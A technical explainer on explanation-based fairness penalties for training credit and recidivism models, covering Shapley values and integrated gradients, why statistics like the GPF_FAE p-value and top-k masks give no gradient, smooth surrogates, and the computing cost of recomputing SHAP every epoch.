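# Training with explanation-based fairness penalties: missing gradients and the cost of SHAP

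## What is an explanation-based fairness penalty?

Banks, courts and employers use machine-learning models to score people, for example on how likely they are to repay a loan or reoffend. Fairness research studies whether these scores disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, the feature (usually sex or race) that defines the groups being compared. Most of this research compares the decisions each group receives. A smaller line of work compares the reasons for those decisions, as far as an explanation method can recover them, and some of it builds the comparison into training. An explanation-based fairness penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the model's explanations for different groups differ more.

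### Same decision, different reasons

Germino, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Difference*, illustrate the concern with an invented pair of loan applicants, a man and a woman who are identical except for sex. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against the woman. Income helps the man much more than education does, while education helps the woman much more than income does. Germino and colleagues see harm in the incentives, because women who face this model do best to avoid debt and pursue education even at the expense of income, which is hard to do. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting a lender from judging men mainly on credit score and women mainly on employment history, even if approval rates are equal.

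Outcome fairness, which some papers call distributive or distributional fairness, is similarity of decisions or error rates across groups. Its simplest measure, demographic parity, is the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Procedural fairness is similarity of the model's reasoning across groups. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, define the group version as similar decision logic for similar data points from different groups. The restriction to similar data points matters because the explanation for a rich applicant's score may properly differ from the explanation for a poor applicant's.

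On real data, a model can look fair by its explanations but not by its outcomes, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network, with no fairness term, on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether US defendants will reoffend. The rates of positive predictions for African-American defendants and others differed by 0.239, well over their limit of 0.10, but a statistical test found no significant difference between the explanations for the two groups (an average p-value of 0.619). Each test used 100 matched pairs, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that the reasoning was the same. Germino and colleagues report the reverse in a single run on data about which law students pass the bar exam. A model trained for outcome fairness had almost identical rates of positive predictions for men and women (a gap of 0.0003), but its explanations for the two sexes differed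 by 0.43 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.03 for a model whose training loss included that measure.

### Attributions and Shapley values

These papers use attributions to compare reasoning numerically. An attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction, and an explainer is the procedure or network that produces attributions for a model. Every attribution depends on a baseline, the reference input (or set of inputs) against which the explainer compares the prediction. For example, an income of 60,000 raises a score only relative to some other income.

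Many of the fairness measures rely on SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on the Shapley value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Lloyd Shapley devised this value in 1953 to divide the joint payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Starting from the baseline, the applicant's features are revealed one at a time, and each one changes the prediction by some amount. That amount depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average over all orders.

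Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features that the explainer treats as known, while the rest keep their baseline values, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction in that state. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the coalition. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

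Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a two-feature model that is small enough to work by hand: $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, at the input $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$. Reveal $x_1$ first and the prediction stays at $f(1,0)=0$; reveal $x_2$ next and it rises to 1, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the other order $x_1$ gets it all. Each order has weight ½, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[f(1,0)-f(0,0)]+\tfrac12\,[f(1,1)-f(0,1)]=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 1=\tfrac12,$$

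and likewise $\phi_2=\tfrac12$. The two attributions add up to 1, the full difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Shapley values always have this property.

If the baseline is $(1,0)$ instead, the first feature already has its final value, so revealing it changes nothing and the attributions become $(0,1)$. The model and the applicant are the same as before, and both sets of attributions are correct for their baselines. A measure that uses one baseline for men and another for women can therefore show a gap that comes from the baselines alone.

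SHAP normally averages over many reference inputs, and there is more than one way to do it. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the known features, then often simplify by filling in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Income and debt seldom are, so a credit model's SHAP values depend on the choice of version.

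### Gradients as attributions

The input gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is an attribution that takes much less computation. It is the slope of the model's output with respect to feature $i$ at the applicant's own values, and neural-network software computes all $d$ slopes in one backward pass. But a slope describes the model only near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$, with baseline 0, the feature accounts for the whole prediction, but its input gradient is zero.

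Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the flat example, the slope is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1. Integrated gradients also add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the baseline prediction.

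None of this makes them Shapley values. The table shows all three attributions for the two functions above and for a third function from Sundararajan and colleagues, with every baseline at zero.

| Model and input | Shapley value | Integrated gradients | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) | (½, ½) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $1-\max(0,1-x)$ at 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

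In the middle row, the smaller feature alone limits the output all along the line, so integrated gradients assign it all the credit. The Shapley value splits the credit because neither feature changes the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective". Because the methods can disagree, training with a fairness penalty that closes the gap between groups in one attribution has no general guarantee of narrowing the gap in another.

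### The penalised objective

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The general objective is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D(\theta),\qquad\text{for example}\qquad D(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\|\phi(f_\theta,x_i)-\phi(f_\theta,\tilde x_i)\bigr\|_1 .$$

The task loss measures prediction errors. The disparity $D$ compares the attributions for each person $x_i$ with those for a counterpart $\tilde x_i$ in the other group, summing the absolute differences across features. Germino and colleagues use the same person with the protected attribute flipped as the counterpart, while Wang and colleagues use the most similar real person from the other group. The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between reducing prediction errors and making attributions more similar.

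Without the task loss, the objective has a useless solution in which the model gives everyone the same score, so all attributions are zero and there is no disparity. When Germino and colleagues trained a network on the attribution term alone, it had the worst average rank of nine methods on AUC and F1, two standard measures of predictive quality. A third term for outcome fairness is also common, since a model can treat similar people alike and still pass on the inequalities in its data. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, use separate $\lambda$ values for the attribution and outcome terms.

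Training minimises $L$ by gradient descent: compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. So the penalty must supply a value and a useful derivative at every step. By the chain rule that derivative has two factors,

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial D}{\partial\phi}\cdot\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial\theta},$$

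how the disparity responds to the attributions, and how the attributions respond to the parameters. If either factor is missing or zero, the penalty has no effect on training.

An invented example shows what "useful" means. Give the man and the woman an income of 1 and a debt of 1, with baselines of 0, and let the score be $(2+ga)\cdot\text{income}-(1+ga)\cdot\text{debt}$, where $a$ is 0 for men and 1 for women and $g$ is a parameter. At $g=1$, the man's attributions are 2 for income and −1 for debt, and the woman's are 3 and −2 (leaving sex itself out of the attribution). Both score 1, so an outcome measure shows no difference between them. The attribution distance is 2, and for any $g$ it is $2|g|$. Its derivative is 2 whenever $g$ is positive, so gradient descent lowers $g$ towards zero, where the two explanations are the same. If the penalty instead recorded only whether the distance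 exceeds 1, it would equal 1 at both $g=1$ and $g=0.99$. Its derivative would be zero, so gradient descent would leave $g$ unchanged even though the penalty correctly flags the model as unfair.

### The two obstacles

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, wanted to train on GPF_FAE, a measure they had proposed the year before. GPF_FAE is the p-value of a statistical test on the SHAP attributions of matched pairs. They say they could not train on it directly because it is non-differentiable, so gradient descent cannot use it, and because training would require explaining the current model again at each epoch (one pass through the training data), for which SHAP is too slow.

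SHAP values have to be recomputed after every update, because they describe a particular model and each update produces a different one. In the example above, the woman's attributions of 3 and −2 are out of date as soon as $g$ moves to 0.9. Wang and colleagues train their networks for 300 rounds, which would mean explaining 300 successive models. Germino and colleagues reach the same conclusion about standard explainers and call refitting one at each step "prohibitively expensive".

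The missing gradient and the slowness of SHAP are separate problems, so fixing one does not fix the other. Wang and colleagues replaced the statistical test with a plain distance, which has a gradient, and replaced SHAP with input gradients, which are faster to compute. They then evaluated the trained model with the original measure. A quantity that replaces an untrainable measure during training is called a surrogate loss. Only experiments can show whether lowering the surrogate also lowers the unfairness that the original measure detects.

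### Chronology

Training losses built from attributions date back to at least 2020. They predate a 2025 paper that presents its method as the first to achieve procedural fairness during training, and a 2026 survey that makes a similar but narrower claim for its authors' own penalty. In March 2020, Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou of the credit-data company Experian put SHAP values into a training loss of the form $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{task}}+\lambda R$ in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*. Their penalty $R$ is narrower than the disparity above. At each iteration they fit a simple second model to the scores, as an outside auditor might, and penalise the protected attribute's SHAP values in that second model. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, from October 2020, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues adapted Shapley values to explain a model's unfairness. They also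 proposed a way to use existing training-time fairness methods to learn a correction to an existing model instead of training a new one.

*Fairness and Explainability* (Zhao, Wang and Derr, December 2022) followed with a loss that has an explicit term for explanation fairness. Here, that refers to a gap in the quality of the explanations two groups receive, not a gap in the attributions themselves.

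In a January 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues presented "the first method to achieve procedural fairness during training". This claim is correct if it means the first method to train towards GPF_FAE, but otherwise it is too broad. Germino and colleagues published their three-part loss later in 2025.

In March 2026 Popoola and Sheppard introduced a penalty on integrated gradients computed against a separate baseline for each group. They accurately describe most earlier explanation-based fairness work as diagnostic. In May their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), called this penalty the first training-time framework to enforce its particular kind of invariance. The claim is plausible when limited to that kind of invariance, and the survey also covers an earlier loss by Germino and colleagues. Popoola and Sheppard introduced two more methods the same month.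 *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* presents a matched-applicant penalty, and *GESD* (2026) measures whether explanations are equally stable across groups and optimises that alongside accuracy and outcome fairness.

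## Which part of the penalty has no gradient?

An explanation-based penalty has three layers. The model turns a person's features into a score, the explainer turns scores into attributions, and a statistic turns the attributions of two groups into one number, the disparity $D$. The chain rule then has one factor per layer:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial D}{\partial\phi}\cdot\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta},$$

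where $f$ stands for every model output that the explainer uses. The right repair depends on which of these factors is missing or zero. Popoola and Sheppard sidestep the question for their measure GESD by using an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient. Anyone who trains by gradient descent has to find the break first, and with neural networks it is usually in the statistic.

### Shapley values have derivatives

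Suppose that the model is a neural network and that the baseline is a fixed set $B$ of reference people. To find $v(S)$, the explainer gives the network the applicant's own values for the features in $S$ and a reference person's values for the rest, and averages the score over all the reference people:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}f_\theta\bigl(x_S,\,b_{N\setminus S}\bigr).$$

*Verified SHAP* (2026), a paper on provable bounds for Shapley values, uses the same kind of average over background data. It writes the weight of a coalition of size $k$ as $w(k)=\frac1d\binom{d-1}{k}^{-1}$, which is the fraction in the Shapley formula in another form. This weight depends only on the number of features, so it stays the same when the parameters change. The derivative of a Shapley value is therefore the same weighted sum, taken over derivatives of the network's output:

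$$\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w(|S|)\left[\frac{\partial v(S\cup\{i\})}{\partial\theta}-\frac{\partial v(S)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

Training software can compute every term on the right. There may be a huge number of terms, but that is a problem of cost.

A network with a single adjustable weight shows this in numbers. Let $f_\theta(x_1,x_2)=\sigma(\theta x_1+x_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. At the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the first feature's Shapley value is

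$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(0)]+\tfrac12\,[\sigma(\theta+1)-\sigma(1)].$$

At $\theta=1$ this equals 0.190, and its derivative is 0.151. Raising $\theta$ to 1.1 should therefore add about 0.015, and the recomputed Shapley value is indeed 0.205.

Estimated Shapley values have derivatives too. Kernel SHAP, an estimator from Lundberg and Lee's paper, tries out a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, write the solution as

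$$\hat\phi=(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}Z^\top Wy.$$

Each row of $Z$ records which features were known in one coalition, $W$ holds the regression weights, and $y$ holds the model's outputs minus its output at the baseline. Only $y$ depends on $\theta$, so the attributions are a linear function of model outputs. Ying and colleagues used this version of SHAP as one of several explainers when training networks to answer questions about images, where they wanted the attributions to match the regions that people had marked as important. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, likewise say that regularising a model on its Shapley values is difficult because computing them takes exponential time, not because a derivative is missing.

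This result holds only if the explainer explains the model's continuous score. If it explains the final decision (approve or reject) instead, every $v(S)$ is an average of zeros and ones, which small parameter changes usually don't affect. If the explainer is itself a gradient, training has to differentiate it again with respect to the parameters. That generally works even in ReLU networks, whose second derivatives with respect to the inputs alone are zero almost everywhere.

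### Trees and detached numbers

Decision trees break the chain of derivatives in the model layer. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds 40,000, and gives everyone who ends at the same leaf the same score. The leaf scores are continuous parameters, so with the questions held fixed, Shapley values have derivatives with respect to them. The questions provide no useful gradient, because moving the cut-off from 40,000 to 40,001 changes nothing unless some input lies in between, and there are no intermediate steps between asking about income and asking about debt.

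Gradient boosting, the usual way to train large collections of trees, adds one tree at a time and fits it to derivatives of the loss with respect to the current predictions. Adding a SHAP penalty would require its derivatives too. *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah, 2025) adds two penalties to LightGBM, a gradient boosting program. One discourages attributions that spread over many features (high entropy), and the other discourages attributions that vary between people. Neither compares protected groups. The procedure computes the penalised loss after each new tree, but the paper doesn't derive a gradient for the penalties or explain how they alter the next tree.

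On average over five classification datasets, entropy fell from 1.83 with ordinary LightGBM to 1.65 with the penalties. The stability score, which the second penalty was meant to raise, fell from 0.865 to 0.860. Without a description of the update step, it is hard to tell how much of either change came from the penalties.

Software can also lose a gradient that exists mathematically. Programs for training neural networks obtain derivatives by recording each operation on the parameters. If an explainer copies the model's scores out as ordinary numbers and finishes the calculation elsewhere, the attributions will be correct, but the training program will treat them as constants. In the loan example of the previous section, the disparity at $g=1$ is 2 and its true derivative is also 2, but the program would use a derivative of 0. Training would run without an error message, and only the task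 loss would change the parameters, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

One can find the cause of a zero gradient by changing a parameter slightly and recomputing the penalty. If the penalty changes although the computed gradient is zero, the program's record of the calculation is broken, and the fix is to write the same formula inside the training program. If the penalty doesn't change, the mathematics itself is flat there, most often in the statistic.

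### GPF_FAE and its p-value

GPF_FAE, the measure that Wang and colleagues could not train on directly, has a statistic of this flat kind. Wang and colleagues compute it on the test data in four steps:

1. Draw 50 people at random from the first group and pair each with the nearest person in the second, by straight-line distance between standardised features. Then draw 50 people from the second group and pair them with the first in the same way.
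2. Compute the vector of SHAP attributions for both members of all 100 pairs. Call the two resulting sets $E_1$ and $E_2$.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
4. Shuffle the group labels many times, recompute the MMD each time, and report a p-value, the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the real one.

A high p-value means that the real grouping separates the attributions no better than a random grouping would. Wang and colleagues count a model as procedurally fair if the p-value is above 0.05.

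The MMD uses a kernel $k$, a similarity score that is 1 for two identical attribution vectors and, in the exponential kernel used here, falls towards 0 as they move apart. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(E_1,E_1)}+\overline{k(E_2,E_2)}-2\,\overline{k(E_1,E_2)}.$$

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) shows that, for a suitable kernel, the MMD between two whole populations is zero only if their distributions are equal. The MMD is smooth in the attributions, except possibly for kinks where two vectors coincide. Steps 1 to 3 therefore leave a usable gradient, but step 4 removes it.

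For example, suppose income has an attribution of 0 for two men and 1 for two women, and the kernel is $k(u,v)=e^{-|u-v|}$. Then $\mathrm{MMD}^2=1+1-2e^{-1}=1.26$. There are six ways to label two of the four people as men. The real labelling and the one that swaps the two groups both give 1.26, while the other four put one actual man and one actual woman in each group and give 0. The exact p-value is therefore 2/6 = 1/3. If training reduces the women's attribution to 0.1, the squared MMD falls to 0.19, but the p-value is still 1/3. It stays there until the attribution reaches exactly 0, where all six labellings tie and the p-value jumps to 1.

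With 200 people there are far too many labellings to try, so the test samples some. Take 1,000 shuffles, the default number for permutation tests in hyppo, a Python package of statistical tests. Write $M$ for the real MMD and $M_r$ for its value after shuffle $r$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{r=1}^{1000}\mathbf 1[M_r\ge M].$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 12 shuffles reach $M$, then $p=0.012$. One step of gradient descent shifts all 1,001 MMD values a little, but $p$ changes only if some $M_r$ crosses $M$. Its derivative is therefore zero between crossings and undefined at a crossing, where $p$ jumps by 0.001. This break in the gradient is visible in the code of Renate, an open-source library for retraining neural networks. The code compares each shuffled MMD with the original, adds one to a plain counter if the shuffled value is larger, and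 computes the p-value from the count. The same function also returns the MMD itself, which does not pass through the counter.

The worst case is $p=0.000$, where no shuffled value reaches $M$. If $M$ is 0.30 and the largest shuffled value is 0.05, training could greatly improve $M$ by lowering it to 0.06 without changing the p-value, assuming the shuffled values stay the same. Very unfair models are in this position. After ordinary training, Wang and colleagues found an average GPF_FAE of 0.000 on two of their seven datasets, both resampled to make them more biased, and 0.002 on a third.

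Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, object to such zeros because a test that tried every possible labelling could never return one. They recommend $(b+1)/(m+1)$, where $b$ of $m$ shuffles reach the observed value. With 1,000 shuffles, the lowest possible result becomes 1/1001. This is a better p-value, but it still changes in steps.

A smooth formula for the p-value would help only partly. For samples larger than 20, hyppo by default replaces the shuffles with a chi-squared approximation, which makes the p-value a continuous function of the test statistic. This removes the steps, but the function is almost flat in its tail, so a very unfair model would still receive almost no gradient.

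GPF_FAE can still be useful for evaluating a finished model. When Wang and colleagues raised the weight on the protected attribute in logistic regression models through 50 values, the average p-value fell progressively on all nine datasets. The measure responds to changes of that size, but gradient descent needs it to respond to very small ones.

### Replacing the p-value

The repair closest to GPF_FAE is to stop after step 3 and train on the MMD. This still compares the full distributions of attributions in the two groups, but it loses the comparison with chance. Two finite samples from identical distributions will usually have an MMD somewhat above zero, and only the shuffles show how much of it to expect from sampling alone. The p-value also depends on the amount of data. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 10 to 500, GPF_FAE recognised their deliberately unfair models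 more reliably with more pairs. An MMD penalty has no built-in cut-off like 0.05, so someone has to choose what MMD is acceptable.

The kernel also needs a suitable width. With $k(u,v)=e^{-|u-v|}$, if the two groups' attributions are 20 units apart, their similarity is about two billionths, and its slope has the same magnitude. The gradient therefore nearly vanishes for the most unfair models, as it does with the p-value. A wider kernel avoids this but is less sensitive to small differences.

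For training, Wang and colleagues chose a different statistic, the average $\ell_1$ distance between partners (the disparity $D$ from the previous section). Unlike the MMD, this distance depends on who is paired with whom. Suppose one man has attributions of 2 for income and −1 for debt while his partner has 0 and 1, and in a second pair the two vectors are swapped. The men and the women then have the same set of attributions, so the MMD is 0, but the average distance between partners is 4. The new statistic is stricter in this respect, and arguably closer to the stated definition of group procedural fairness, which requires similar logic for similar people.

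In other respects the average distance is more lenient than the p-value. If every woman's attribution for income is 0.01 above her partner's and there is little other variation, the distance is tiny, but the difference can be highly significant in a permutation test. The distance also depends on scale. Halving every attribution halves it, even if the pattern of unequal treatment stays the same, so making a model's scores less spread out can lower the penalty. This affects the p-value much less, because the MMDs of the shuffled groups shrink as well. In the four-person example, the p-value stayed at one third even though the women's attribution fell by nine tenths.

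### Top-k masks

Zhao and colleagues compare the quality of explanations because they consider it controversial to compare attributions directly. They argue that explanations naturally differ between people and that it takes expert knowledge to decide which differences indicate bias. They measure quality by fidelity, the drop in performance after hiding the features that the explainer ranks highest. In their experiments, they hide only the top feature, by setting it to zero. A person's quality score $Q_i$ is 1 if this turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

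They then take the $K$ per cent of people with the highest quality scores and define two gaps:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{REF}}=\bigl|P(i\in\text{top }K\mid a=0)-P(i\in\text{top }K\mid a=1)\bigr|,$$

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}}=\bigl|\overline{Q}_{\text{top }K,\,a=0}-\overline{Q}_{\text{top }K,\,a=1}\bigr|.$$

The ratio-based $\Delta_{\mathrm{REF}}$ compares the share of members in each group who have high-quality explanations. The value-based $\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}}$ compares the average quality of those members' explanations between the groups.

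These numbers depend on three discrete choices: which feature to hide, whether a prediction is correct, and which people are in the top $K$ per cent. For example, if income has an attribution of 2.00 and education 1.99, the explainer hides income. A slight change in the parameters can reverse the order and switch the mask to education. Until that happens, the mask is constant, so its derivative is zero.

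A constant mask doesn't block every gradient, because the masked input still goes through the model. Zhao and colleagues also define fidelity as the drop in the predicted probability of the correct answer. With the mask held fixed, that version has a gradient, although it leaves out any effect the parameters have on the ranking of features. For stability, they instead used whether predictions were correct, which removes the remaining gradient.

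Their Comprehensive Fairness Algorithm (CFA) trains on neither gap. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents a person internally just before the final classification. At each step, CFA computes everyone's embedding, finds and hides each person's most important feature, and computes the embedding again. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\bigl[\,\mathrm{dist}(H_0,H_1)+\mathrm{dist}(H^m_0,H^m_1)\,\bigr],$$

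where $H_0$ and $H_1$ are the two groups' embeddings, the superscript $m$ marks those computed with the feature hidden, and the distances compare people with the same true label. Gradients pass through the embeddings and not through the choice of mask.

This changes the training objective, because CFA penalises groups for having different embeddings even when their explanations are equal in quality. Matching embeddings don't guarantee equal quality either. For example, half of each group could have correct predictions before masking, and half after. In the first group, the same people have correct predictions both times, so every quality score is 0. In the second, the two halves swap, so half the scores are 1 and half are −1. The two groups' embeddings can still match both before and after masking, even though the second group has all the highest quality scores.

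The results are correspondingly mixed. The table gives averages over five runs, multiplied by 100, for an ordinary network and for CFA. *Por* and *Math* are datasets of pupils' results in Portuguese and mathematics.

| Dataset | $\Delta_{\mathrm{REF}}$, ordinary | $\Delta_{\mathrm{REF}}$, CFA | $\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}}$, ordinary | $\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}}$, CFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 4.45 | 1.98 | 2.10 | 2.70 |
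| German credit | 4.50 | 10.02 | 8.85 | 12.87 |
| Por | 8.68 | 4.66 | 4.44 | 4.70 |
| Math | 9.60 | 6.08 | 4.22 | 4.00 |

$\Delta_{\mathrm{REF}}$ fell on three of the four datasets, but $\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}}$ fell on only one, and every change in $\Delta_{\mathrm{VEF}}$ was smaller than the variation between runs. CFA did better on outcomes, and on German credit it cut the gap in positive predictions from 39.8 to 7.2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker explanation results partly to the interaction of several objectives and partly to choosing each final model by an overall score, in which better predictions can outweigh worse explanation fairness. They may well be right, but the distance between embeddings is also only loosely related to the gaps it is meant to reduce.

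A soft top-$k$ mask would stay closer to the original measures. It hides a fraction of each feature, with the fractions adding up to $k$, instead of hiding one feature completely. For $k=1$, a common choice is to make the fractions proportional to $e^{|\phi_i|/T}$, where the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the mask favours the largest attribution in absolute value. With attributions of 2.0 and 1.9 and $T=0.1$, the mask hides 73 per cent of the first feature and 27 per cent of the second. The fractions change smoothly with the attributions, so the ranking now has a gradient.

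The drawback is that fidelity now measures the effect of partly removing several features rather than fully removing the most important one, and the model has to score an applicant with, say, 27 per cent of their income and 73 per cent of their education. Lowering the temperature makes the mask more like the original, but it also makes the gradient tiny unless the features' attributions are nearly tied. At $T=0.1$, the slope is over 4,000 times smaller when the two features' attributions differ by 1 than when they differ by 0.1.

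### Decision thresholds

The correct-or-incorrect step in fidelity comes from a threshold. The model approves an applicant whose score is at least 0.5, so raising a score from 0.60 to 0.61 doesn't change the decision. Accuracy, F1 and demographic parity also depend on thresholded decisions, so the task and outcome terms used alongside an attribution penalty can have the same problem.

Han, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *AnyLoss*, replace the threshold with a steep sigmoid:

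$$A(p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L(p-0.5)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the model's score, no longer a p-value, and $L$ is an amplifier. With $L=25$, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.92, so the applicant counts as 0.92 of an approval. Adding up these fractions gives approximate counts of true and false positives and negatives. Any of the usual measures can be calculated from these counts, and the result has a gradient.

The slope of the curve is $L\,A(p)\,(1-A(p))$. At $L=25$ it is 1.75 for a score of 0.6 but only 0.001 for a score of 0.9, so people near the threshold dominate training. A larger $L$ brings the fractions closer to real decisions but makes this imbalance worse. Han and colleagues found that learning stopped abruptly at $L=100$, because the computer rounded $A(p)$ to exactly 0 or 1 and the slope became zero. If $L$ is too small, the function can move scores towards 0.5 instead of towards 0 or 1. At $L=5$,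 for example, a score of 0.1 becomes 0.12. For scores between 0.01 and 0.99, Han and colleagues give a valid range for $L$ of 9.38 to 74.97.

Germino and colleagues use AnyLoss for the F1 term that accompanies their attribution penalty, and they choose $L$ from 5, 25 and 75. Only 25 lies inside that range, although 75 is just above it.

The smoothing also changes the quantity that training reduces. Suppose two men both score 0.6, while one woman scores 0.6 and another 0.4. The model approves all the men and half the women, a gap of 0.50. With $L=25$, the smoothed gap is 0.42. Training can shrink the smoothed gap by moving scores slightly without changing any decisions, so the real gap needs checking separately.

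### Breaks that do no harm

Some non-differentiable parts of these penalties cause little trouble. The $\ell_1$ distance has a kink, because the slope of $|u|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at $u=0$. Training software assigns a slope at that point, usually 0, which is sensible because the penalty is meant to bring the difference to zero. Everywhere else the slope has a constant size, so the penalty's effect doesn't weaken as the difference shrinks. The worst likely effect is that the attributions hover around equality instead of settling exactly on it.

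Random sampling doesn't remove the gradient either, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the parameters. Choosing different coalitions for Kernel SHAP at each step makes the gradient noisier, but the derivative still exists for each sample.

Nearest-neighbour matching needs no gradient here, because Wang and colleagues match every person in the training data before training starts, using only the input features. The pairs therefore don't depend on the parameters. If the matching used the network's embeddings instead, a small change in distance during training could give someone a completely different partner, and the penalty would jump each time this happened.

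Poorly matched pairs distort the penalty but don't affect whether it has a gradient. Wang and colleagues built models from features that were only weakly correlated with the protected attribute, expecting them to count as fair. On eight datasets GPF_FAE was at least 0.94, but on German credit it was 0.525. The German credit test set had only 200 people, too few for 100 close pairs. Choosing pairs from all 1,000 people in the dataset reduced the average distance between partners from 2.77 to 2.33 and raised GPF_FAE to 0.708. A training penalty that used such distant pairs would push the model to give similar explanations to people who are not very similar.

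## What does it cost to compute SHAP values in every epoch?

A neural network's Shapley values have derivatives, so gradient descent could use them if the computing time were affordable. The expense comes from scoring the same person over and over. Each coalition needs a score for every baseline row, each person has their own coalitions, and every update to the network makes the old scores obsolete. The total is a product:

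$$\text{evaluations}=\text{people}\times\text{coalitions}\times\text{baseline rows}\times\text{epochs}.$$

### The cost on the Adult data

Adult is a set of US census records often used to test fairness methods. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Wang and colleagues use 48,842 records and train for 300 epochs on four fifths of them, or 39,073 people. Each record has 14 features, so there are $2^{14}=16{,}384$ coalitions of features.

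With a single baseline row, scoring every coalition for every person takes 640 million evaluations per epoch. KernelSHAP scores only a sample of coalitions. According to the SHAP package's documentation, the default sample size is twice the number of features plus 2,048, which is 2,076 here. With 100 baseline rows, this takes $39{,}073\times2{,}076\times100$, or 8.1 billion, evaluations per epoch. Ordinary training scores each person once per epoch, so the explanations require 207,600 times as many evaluations.

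| Method | Evaluations per person | Per epoch | 300 epochs | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 39,073 | 12 million | 4.26 seconds |
| All coalitions, 1 baseline row | 16,384 | 640 million | 192 billion | 19 hours |
| Permutation sampling, 100 rows | 30,000 | 1.2 billion | 352 billion | 36 hours |
| KernelSHAP, 100 rows | 207,600 | 8.1 billion | 2.4 trillion | 10 days |
| All coalitions, 100 rows | 1,638,400 | 64 billion | 19 trillion | 81 days |

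Only the first time is a measurement, which Wang and colleagues made on a 64-core server. The others are extrapolated from it, assuming that every extra evaluation takes as long as an ordinary one, including the backward pass. They may be far too high for good hardware. A network with 14 inputs and 32 hidden nodes needs about 480 multiplications per score. If a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass, the KernelSHAP row amounts to about $7\times10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, and a graphics processor sustaining $10^{13}$ per second would finish in 12 minutes. Real programs run well below that speed on such small matrices. The factor of 207,600 is much harder to manage with a larger network. With a million weights, the same processor would need 17 days even at $10^{13}$ operations per second.

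The number of features matters even more. Wang and colleagues' version of COMPAS has 7 features, which gives only 128 coalitions. By the same scaling, an exact SHAP penalty with one baseline row would take about two and a half minutes. Their largest dataset, KDD, has 36 features and 69 billion coalitions. The count also depends on how the data are coded. Germino and colleagues turn each category in Adult into its own column, which gives 94 columns and about $2\times10^{28}$ coalitions, unless the explainer treats all the columns from one original feature as a single feature.

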